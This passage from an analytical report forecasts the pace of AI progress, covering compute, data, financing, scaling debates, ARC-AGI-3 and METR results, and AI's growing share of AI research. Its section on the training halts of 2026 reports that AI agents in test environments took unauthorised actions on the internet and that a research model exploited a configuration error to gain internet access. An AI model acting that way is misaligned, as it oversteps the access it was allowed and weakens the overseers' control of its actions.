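Chip production is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips. AI memory is also scarce, and Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that Samsung expects the shortage to get worse in 2027.

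The leading developers have grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. If they start at 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have 80% within five years. By then they can hardly grow faster than the industry as a whole. Developers could also expand training runs by using chips that now run experiments or serve customers, but that is also a one-time gain.

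Construction times may slow growth earlier. Epoch AI's 2025 article on lead times estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see the return on one step before paying for the next therefore have to wait longer each time. On this reasoning, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035 instead of about 2030.

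There is no clear sign yet of the expected slowdown. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies can also shorten the wait by committing money before they see returns, as several did in 2026.

### Data

Data is the limit with the widest range of estimates. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable supply. After allowing for quality and for reusing the same data, Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens, the word fragments or similar units that a model processes. The upper figure is 50 times the lower one but supports a training run with about 3,000 times as much compute, because the data needed grows only with roughly the square root of compute.

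The LessWrong essay *Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic, projecting that natural text will run out around 2029. Developers can make more data by having models generate text or practise tasks in simulated environments, and Genewein and colleagues think this may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. These methods work best when a computer can check the results, so useful data could run out for some kinds of work long before it does for mathematics or programming.

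### Money

Investors have so far financed growth well ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing capacity for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, a chip supplier, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for the largest protected part. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on scaling. That is reasonable for the next year or two, but a supplier's guarantee is least reliable when the whole AI industry is in a slump.

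The largest buyers show signs of strain. Spending on buildings and equipment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing only 23%. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the group's spending would overtake its operating cash around the third quarter of the year, and that Meta's would do so about a year later. But Meta's spending exceeded its operating cash flow in that same third quarter, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on the German stock-market site Aktiencheck. Amazon had spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over twelve months, and Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in one day after it reported results.

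The companies have kept spending anyway. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), also from Aktiencheck, puts the four firms' third-quarter capital spending at about $203 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five largest buyers issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects such capital spending to reach as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

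Even so, the present rate can't last long on borrowed money. Anthropic's spending on compute has quadrupled each year, to an annualised rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Three more years of that would take it to about $2.5 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the industry's compute, the whole industry's spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring the industry's spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or perhaps 7% of world output.

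Only an AI-driven economic boom could pay for that, and takeoff might provide one. About $10 trillion a year is at stake at the 20% mark, so investors have a reason to keep paying if AI gets near it before about 2029. If it doesn't, money may become the tightest limit just when progress looks disappointing. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise forecasts that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that every major trend can feasibly continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons a trend might not continue.

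### Ord's argument for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, thinks the slowdown will start earlier because of how developers now spend their compute. When larger pretraining runs began to yield smaller gains, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning at run time. Both were cheap to expand at first. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by 9%. Once it accounts for half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

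*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning scales "surprisingly poorly" and that most of its gains come from helping models make good use of longer reasoning. Ord estimates that ten times more reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times more reasoning. He concludes that more of AI's progress will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model is used, rather than only once as training does.

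In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, Ord forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining. He thought they could probably afford another tenfold increase after that, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times the usual pretraining compute. He expected only a slight slowdown in 2026, so continued progress that year is weak evidence against his forecast.

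A reader in the same discussion raised OpenAI's argument that although costs may be rising exponentially, so is the value of what the models can do. If a system that can work for twice as long is worth more than twice as much, customers may pay for more than twice the compute. This is plausible for tasks where an almost finished job is worth little, and the growth in AI companies' revenue supports it. But the argument holds only while customers get enough value to cover each larger bill.

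Another reply, in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, is that progress has other sources. With algorithms improving by a factor of about 3 a year and hardware by about 1.4, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if AI investment held its share of the economy. This is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop, but it doesn't refute Ord, because tenfold every 1.6 years is still slower than tenfold every year, and algorithms may improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

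Longer reasoning also affects Davidson's clock directly, because an AI that needs very expensive reasoning could be able to do a job long before automating it is profitable. The delay may be short, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a given piece of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in a little over three years.

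### A slowdown is not a plateau

In a slowdown, each tenfold increase in effective compute still adds as much ability as before, but developers take longer to achieve that increase. A slowdown and a plateau can look alike on a chart of ability against time. A chart of ability against effective compute distinguishes them, because the curve flattens only at a plateau.

A slowdown alone can make takeoff very long, even if no new paradigm is needed. Crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes about 4 years at the recent rate, 8 years at 0.5 OOMs a year, and 16 years at 0.25. It would take about 6 years if investment stopped growing but algorithms kept improving as fast as now, and about 10 if the rate of algorithmic progress also halved. AI help with research would shorten all these times.

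*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a more severe slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow but sees no reason for a "wall" in 2029, because even with flat spending, companies would add to their stock of chips for years, the chips would improve and researchers could keep training new models.

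The length of takeoff depends on when a slowdown happens as well as how large it is. Suppose the gap is 4 OOMs and growth falls in 2029 from 1 OOM a year to 0.5. If AI reaches the 20% mark in 2027, it crosses half the gap before the slowdown and takeoff lasts 6 years, compared with 8 years if it reaches the mark after 2029. A temporary slowdown that ends before AI reaches the mark delays AGI without lengthening takeoff.

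If chips or electricity are scarce, developers also immediately use whatever they can get, so no large compute overhang, or stock of unused hardware, builds up. A plateau in what models can learn could leave much more hardware available, especially if companies keep building data centres to serve the AI they already have.

### The training halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 because of security incidents, not because of a shortage or plateau. Each paused some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier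 AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with tighter security, and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

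There is no sign that the companies cited safety to hide disappointing results. They said they were worried about controlling models that were becoming more capable, and both were still expanding their compute. Six weeks is also short compared with the delays that matter for takeoff, since at 1 OOM a year it amounts to about 0.1 OOMs of growth. But a slowdown that governments enforced for years could hold back effective compute as much as a shortage of chips or money.

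## Judging whether scaled-up systems would still lack something

Even if chips, power, data and money remain sufficient, larger models could keep improving at most of what they already do but never acquire some ability that AGI needs. Progress toward AGI would then plateau no matter how fast effective compute grew, and the last cognitive tasks would require a new paradigm.

Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the "capability crux" and divide it into two questions, whether scaling laws will keep holding and whether the abilities that scale brings will amount to general intelligence. Optimists argue that the laws have held over several orders of magnitude and that there is no principled reason for them to fail at any particular point. They also think models with such varied abilities must be learning something general. Sceptics argue that fluent text doesn't require understanding, and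 that current systems lack causal reasoning and models of the world. Some add that these systems couldn't invent the architecture that would fix them, so people would have to. If so, AI would do little to shorten the research pause.

Dario Amodei, the clearest optimist among the heads of AI laboratories, predicted in January 2026 that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Yann LeCun still held in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Both have a stake in the answer, since Amodei sells language models and LeCun is developing an alternative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts deep learning more broadly. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI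 has arrived*.

The sceptics don't all have the same missing ability in mind. Five candidates come up repeatedly, and the evidence on them differs a lot.

### Learning on the job

New employees often become valuable only over months, as they learn from their mistakes and find out how the organisation works. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use information in its context (the text it can take into account at one time), but it loses that information when the context is cleared.

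In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy gives this as one reason he expects AGI to take about another decade. Measurements offer some support for his concern. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 attempt to score AI systems on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and long-term memory was among the critical deficits.

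Making a model larger doesn't by itself solve the problem of fixed parameters. Training the model on each day's experience isn't an easy fix either, because the usual methods need many examples and can damage skills it already has.

The best reply is that developers can get the same result by letting a model keep notes and search them, and by retraining it every few months on records of its work. Every copy then benefits from what one copy learned, which no human workforce can match. Davidson's definition of "readily automate" also allows a year for engineering, so a company could spend that time training a system on its own records. The reply is convincing for jobs that leave good records, but less so for jobs where people learn things they never write down, or where the work changes faster than anyone can retrain the model.

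### Learning from few examples

People learn from far less data than language models do. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the arguments as a debate between a fictional believer and sceptic. The sceptic points out that GPT-4 was trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input. Yet models of the time could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but fail to identify him when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

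The sceptic estimates that training a model to write a scientific paper would take 10^35 FLOP and 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have. That much data is equivalent to 2 billion years of human input. The sceptic argues that if 20,000 years of input produces only mediocre reasoning, 2 billion may not produce good reasoning, because the models aren't generalising.

The sceptic also doubts that the training method allows insight. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently. Training, by contrast, changes a network through a huge number of small adjustments, so an idea has to appear many times in many contexts before the model can use it widely.

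Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2025 that models generalise much worse than people, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform them.

Patel's believer replies that the comparison is unfair, because people are born with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The believer also argues that much of the text models learn from is irrelevant to any job, and that predicting the next word is a poor way to practise most work. If models reached GPT-4's level despite this, better data and a better training task could make them much more capable.

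A very inefficient learner could still do most of the world's work, because a developer pays for training once and can then run millions of copies. But this requires enough examples, or a computer that can generate them, so it doesn't help with a new scientific field or a problem that only one company has. Inefficient learning therefore seems more likely to leave certain kinds of task unautomated than to hold back all of them equally.

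### Handling novel problems

A model may do well on a problem because it has seen thousands of similar ones. Sarma and colleagues cite work showing that models fail on tasks unlike their training data and reason inconsistently over several steps, though researchers dispute whether more scale would fix this. IBM's *Beyond big models*, an article based mainly on the views of IBM researcher Francesca Rossi, attributes such failures to the lack of a conceptual model of reality.

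François Chollet, who introduced the ARC tests in 2019, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many skills it has. By that definition, a model could pass every professional exam and still not be very intelligent. The first two versions of ARC used static puzzles. The third, ARC-AGI-3, tests exploration, memory, planning and the ability to discover a goal. In its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation that runs the tests hoped the new scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

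The test consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and must learn by trial and error what the moves do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Each level combines the rules in a harder way. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and human testers could solve all of them. Developers can see 25 of the games. Another 55 are for evaluations run by the organisers, and 55 more are for a private competition.

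*Schema* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for such games, explains the scoring. An agent earns credit for each level it completes, with later levels counting more, and loses credit if it takes more actions than a person playing for the first time. The penalty is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the benchmark of the same name in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to an ARC Prize post. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a later ARC Prize post, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves.

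The scoring exaggerates how sudden the improvement was. An agent that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person would score 1%, while one that took 1.25 times as many would score 64%. Sarma and colleagues mention a similar finding that some "emergent" abilities stop looking sudden when researchers use a smoother measure. But the early models failed to finish most levels at all, so Astra's success at them is a real gain.

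### The dispute over harnesses

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can keep using them. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, at a cost of $19,000 instead of $26,000.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness understates what its models can do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

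TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the opposing case. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Much early coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

TNW is right about that comparison, but the harness explains only the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, not the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both models in that second comparison used the standard harness. The standard harness is the fairer test for comparing companies, but the adapter result also counts when judging whether the current paradigm can handle novelty, since saving a model's reasoning and summarising its history are ordinary engineering.

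The adapter result also weakens the argument about learning on the job. Astra learned the rules of an unfamiliar game and used them on later levels without changing its parameters. It did this much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize found that it turned the rules into compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But a game takes far less time than the months over which an employee improves.

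At the recent rate of 1 OOM a year, effective compute grew only about threefold, or half an OOM, between March and September. In that time, an ability that had seemed almost absent appeared. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this came from scale and how much from training on similar games, since developers can see from the 25 public ones what to train for. Even so, anyone who predicted that current methods could not pass such a test should now be less confident that they cannot close the other gaps.

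Real problems differ from these games in ways that favour people. The games have fixed rules, clean images, quick feedback and a guaranteed solution. A researcher with a puzzling result may not know whether it is a discovery or an instrument error, and may wait months to find out.

### Reliability over long tasks

Small errors accumulate over a long job, and the worker has to notice when a plan has stopped working. Patel's sceptic argued in 2023 that training on text gives models very little practice at month-long work. At the time, GPT-4 could complete only 1.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software changes, and Claude 2 could complete 4.8%.

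METR has since measured this more directly. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster after 2024. This trend is strong evidence against the view that training on text limits models to short tasks.

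METR can no longer reliably measure the 50% horizons of the best models, because its current set has too few tasks long enough that these models fail about half of them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The lack of precise new records since then is therefore not evidence of either a plateau or continued doubling.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most employers want. If a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, it would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 99% requires a horizon 69 times longer, which is about six doublings, or two years at four months each. So demanding reliability delays automation but doesn't prevent it, provided the trend continues and failures are random. A model that fails because it can't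 do a necessary step won't succeed by trying for longer.

The measured tasks are mostly software problems whose solutions a computer can check. Real projects have vaguer goals and more context. METR also ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used the much weaker models of early 2025, so it is poor evidence about AI today. But it shows that strong test results needn't translate into faster work, and that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up.

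Sarma and colleagues report an older comparison of AI agents with human experts on research engineering. The agents did better with short time limits, but the experts gained more from extra time. If the best models still showed this pattern on projects lasting weeks, that would be better evidence of a missing ability than an occasional failure. Testing this would take expensive projects and human experts willing to spend weeks on them.

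### A model of the physical world

LeCun objects that a system trained to predict text lacks sensory grounding, a model of the world and the ability to plan. People know that a cup pushed off a table will fall, so nobody needs to write this down. AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, develops the argument in a chapter on embodied AI, meaning AI with a body. Text leaves out much common sense because writers assume that readers have it. Watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, because a passive observer mostly learns which events occur together. A robot can learn what causes what by pushing things.

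More text would do little to fill this gap if text doesn't contain the missing information. More video might also fail if the system needs to act.

Patel's believer answers that accurate prediction forces a network to model whatever produced the text. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then reconstruct the position on the board from the network's internal workings. The experiment shows that a network trained to predict can form a model of a world, but Othello is far simpler than the physical world, and its move lists contain everything needed to reconstruct the game. Text may contain too little information about the physical world for a network to do the same.

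Developers can also train networks on images and video as well as text, and let them act in simulations or through robots. AAAI accepts that a system doesn't strictly need a body to learn causes, and so far sees no intrinsic obstacle to embodied systems performing at human level.

A weak model of the physical world matters less because AGI covers only cognitive work. A plumber needs some physical understanding to diagnose a leak, but most remote office work requires much less. This weakness could stop AI from automating all cognitive work but have little effect on law, accounting or programming. AI could also still do most AI research, which happens largely on computers.

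### What surveys of researchers show

The AAAI panel also asked the association's community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This is the most direct survey evidence on the question.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, so the 76% was probably calculated from fewer than 475 people's answers.

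The wording doesn't make clear whether "current AI approaches" has the narrow, middle or wide reading. Someone who expected a better architecture to lead to AGI within ten years could still answer "very unlikely". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question more narrowly, as being about scaling up large language models.

Another answer suggests that many respondents thought symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, were missing. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The respondents may overrate these methods because their community has a long tradition of using them. People at the leading laboratories know more about unpublished results, but they may be biased in the opposite direction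 because they profit from optimism.

The panel's results are also dated, because it worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Its respondents had not seen Astra learn unfamiliar games or models complete software tasks that take people a full working day. The 76% is good evidence that doubt was common among academic researchers then, but much weaker evidence of what the same people would answer now.

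Sarma and colleagues also attach dates to their two kinds of paradigm shift advocate. Those who want targeted improvements expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. These categories help identify positions, but a forecaster who believes a new paradigm is needed still doesn't know how long it will take to find. RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting under human direction and review, so the report is better used as a guide to the debate than as independent evidence for either side.

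It sensibly proposes testing whether models trained in runs costing $10 billion or more do well on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long multistep tasks. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons each cover only part of this, and results on both have moved in the optimists' favour.

### Turning the evidence into a probability

A forecaster needs a probability that the current paradigm can reach AGI if developers keep scaling it. In 2023, Patel put 70% on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware reaching AGI by 2040, and 30% on the sceptic being right about language models and "anything even roughly in that vein". These two outcomes leave out a third, in which current methods suffice but take until after 2040. It is better to estimate first whether the paradigm will suffice, and then separately estimate when it would reach AGI.

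A forecaster can start by estimating the chance that developers will close each gap without a new paradigm. Suppose that chance is 85% for each of the five. If the gaps were independent, the chance of closing all of them would be 0.85^5, or about 44%. If they all came from one underlying weakness, it would be 85%. The true figure is probably in between, because a system that learned well from few examples would also be better at novel problems and at learning on the job. Physical understanding looks more separate. The forecaster should then lower the estimate to account for gaps that nobody has listed.

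A new result should change the estimate according to how much more likely it was if current methods suffice than if they don't. Suppose the forecaster began 2026 at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She thinks a result like Astra's had a 50% chance that year if current methods suffice and a 20% chance if they don't. The result then multiplies her odds by 2.5, raising her estimate to about 79%. If she thinks it had a 40% chance even if current methods fall short, her odds rise by only a quarter, to about 65%.

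Those inputs are illustrative, and most of the disagreement is about the second one. Results on ARC-AGI-3 should shift a forecaster's estimate more than results on a knowledge test, because it was designed to resist memorisation, but less than success at months of varied, poorly defined work. A probability between one-half and three-quarters that the current paradigm is enough seems defensible. To justify a much higher estimate, a forecaster would need evidence from long, messy tasks that nobody has yet. Anyone giving a much lower one has to explain why AI systems keep exceeding the limits predicted for them.

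Beating a benchmark doesn't prove that a system is general, because a system that lacks some ability could still pass. Models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the 90% or so that experts get. Patel's sceptic looked at a random sample of the questions and found that most tested memory, so models could nearly match experts on the test while being unable to do the experts' jobs. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra's performance a "meaningful step change", but ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a failed benchmark as proof of a permanent limit. Anyone who drew that conclusion from the 0.50% score in March was badly wrong by September.

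The other common error is to change what "current methods" means after each success. Optimists can count every new technique as scaling, so that their claim can never fail, while sceptics can call each successful technique a new paradigm, so that scaling never gets the credit. Reinforcement learning, long reasoning and preserved memory could each be classified either way. A forecaster can avoid this error by writing down, before the next result, which methods count as current and which failure would change her mind.

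## Estimating how much work AI could do at a plateau

The level of a plateau is the share of cognitive tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can take over without the ability it lacks. If AI lacks only the ability to learn on the job, and tasks that need it account for 30% of the pay for cognitive work, AI would plateau at 70%.

Nobody knows which ability is missing, if any, so a forecaster has to consider several levels at which AI might plateau. The level determines how much research AI can do, and how much money it can earn, while people look for a new paradigm.

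### Why a method could stall partway

Davidson's list of features that make a task easy for AI suggests how a method could succeed at much of the economy's work and fail at the rest. Training is easier if the model can learn from examples that last seconds instead of months, if the task resembles the next-word prediction that language models are already trained on, and if people have left many demonstrations of it. It also helps if an answer is easier to check than to produce, because developers can then generate training data and users can trust the results. Practice in simulation is useful only if the skill carries over to the real world.

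Machines also have advantages at tasks that reward memorising a lot of information or staying alert without sleep. Finally, people will hand over a task sooner if mistakes do little harm, and driving is hard to automate partly because mistakes can be deadly. Translating product descriptions has nearly all of these features, while negotiating a merger has almost none, since it takes months, leaves few records to learn from and mistakes can be extremely expensive.

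Recent progress fits this list. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on that setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

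Davidson notes that the brain-size argument for a small effective compute gap puts ability on a single scale, which leaves out this unevenness. A chess program has no sensible place on such a scale, since it can beat every person at chess and do nothing else. If the scale were accurate, AI that could do a fifth of paid human work would be close to doing all of it, and a plateau in between would be a coincidence. But if AI's abilities are uneven, it could easily stall at partial automation.

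### Why jobs are hard to automate in part

The opposing argument is that employers need whole jobs done. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but few consist entirely of them.

Suppose every job has ten tasks, and AI has a 90% chance of being able to do each task. If the chances are independent, AI can do all ten in only 35% of jobs. With a 50% chance for each task, it can do all ten in about one job in a thousand. Tasks in the same job often need similar abilities, so the real figures would be higher, but AI could still perform many tasks long before it could take over many jobs.

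Handing a single task to AI also takes time, because someone has to check the result. Suppose the task takes an employee an hour and AI gets it right half the time. If checking takes 20 minutes, the average time falls to 50 minutes, including redoing failures. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes, and the employee would be faster without AI.

This matters for Davidson's clock, because AI that could perform half of all tasks might readily automate far fewer. A small further improvement might then let it take over whole jobs at once. AI would tend to stall well below or well above 50%, so plateaus near that level would be less common than the unevenness of AI's abilities suggests.

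But employers can split jobs when the savings are large enough, and new companies can organise their work around AI from the start. Davidson also notes that people have often found simple ways to automate large fractions of labour. So the difficulty of partial automation narrows the gap between partial and full automation but probably doesn't close it.

### How much AI research AI does now

The most direct measurements come from AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led less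 than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in Claude's ability, because work counts only when Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it. If Claude was close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have added them all to the count. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risk.

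Supervision can still take a lot of work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That figure covers only successful tasks, so agents must have succeeded without help in fewer than half of all attempts. It doesn't show how much help they needed, which could have been one line of advice or a new experimental design.

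AI seems further along in engineering than in research judgment. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's published results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a harder task, answering unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, and authors who have already studied a question may be hard to satisfy. Still, Davidson's list predicts this contrast, because reproducing a result, unlike original research, has a known answer.

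### What AI help does to the pace of research

A newer estimate covers the combined effect of all this help. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for about 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

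Researchers at Anthropic still used AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's view, which is that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

METR warns that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR also says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

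Employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised an earlier company survey for its sample size and question framing. Even if the polls were accurate, a company whose employees were 12 times as productive could progress only twice as fast if it lacked compute for experiments.

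### From more code to more output

Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review had become the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If writing code takes a third of a project's time, making it instantaneous would make the project only 1.5 times as fast.

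Thomas Kwa of METR reaches a higher figure (Kwa 2026). Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. His assumption about the new code is also doubtful, because people have less reason to keep code short and useful when writing it takes almost no effort.

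Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). This is what we would expect if coding has sped up much more than other parts of software development, though each release may also contain more than before, and downloads depend partly on how much software people want.

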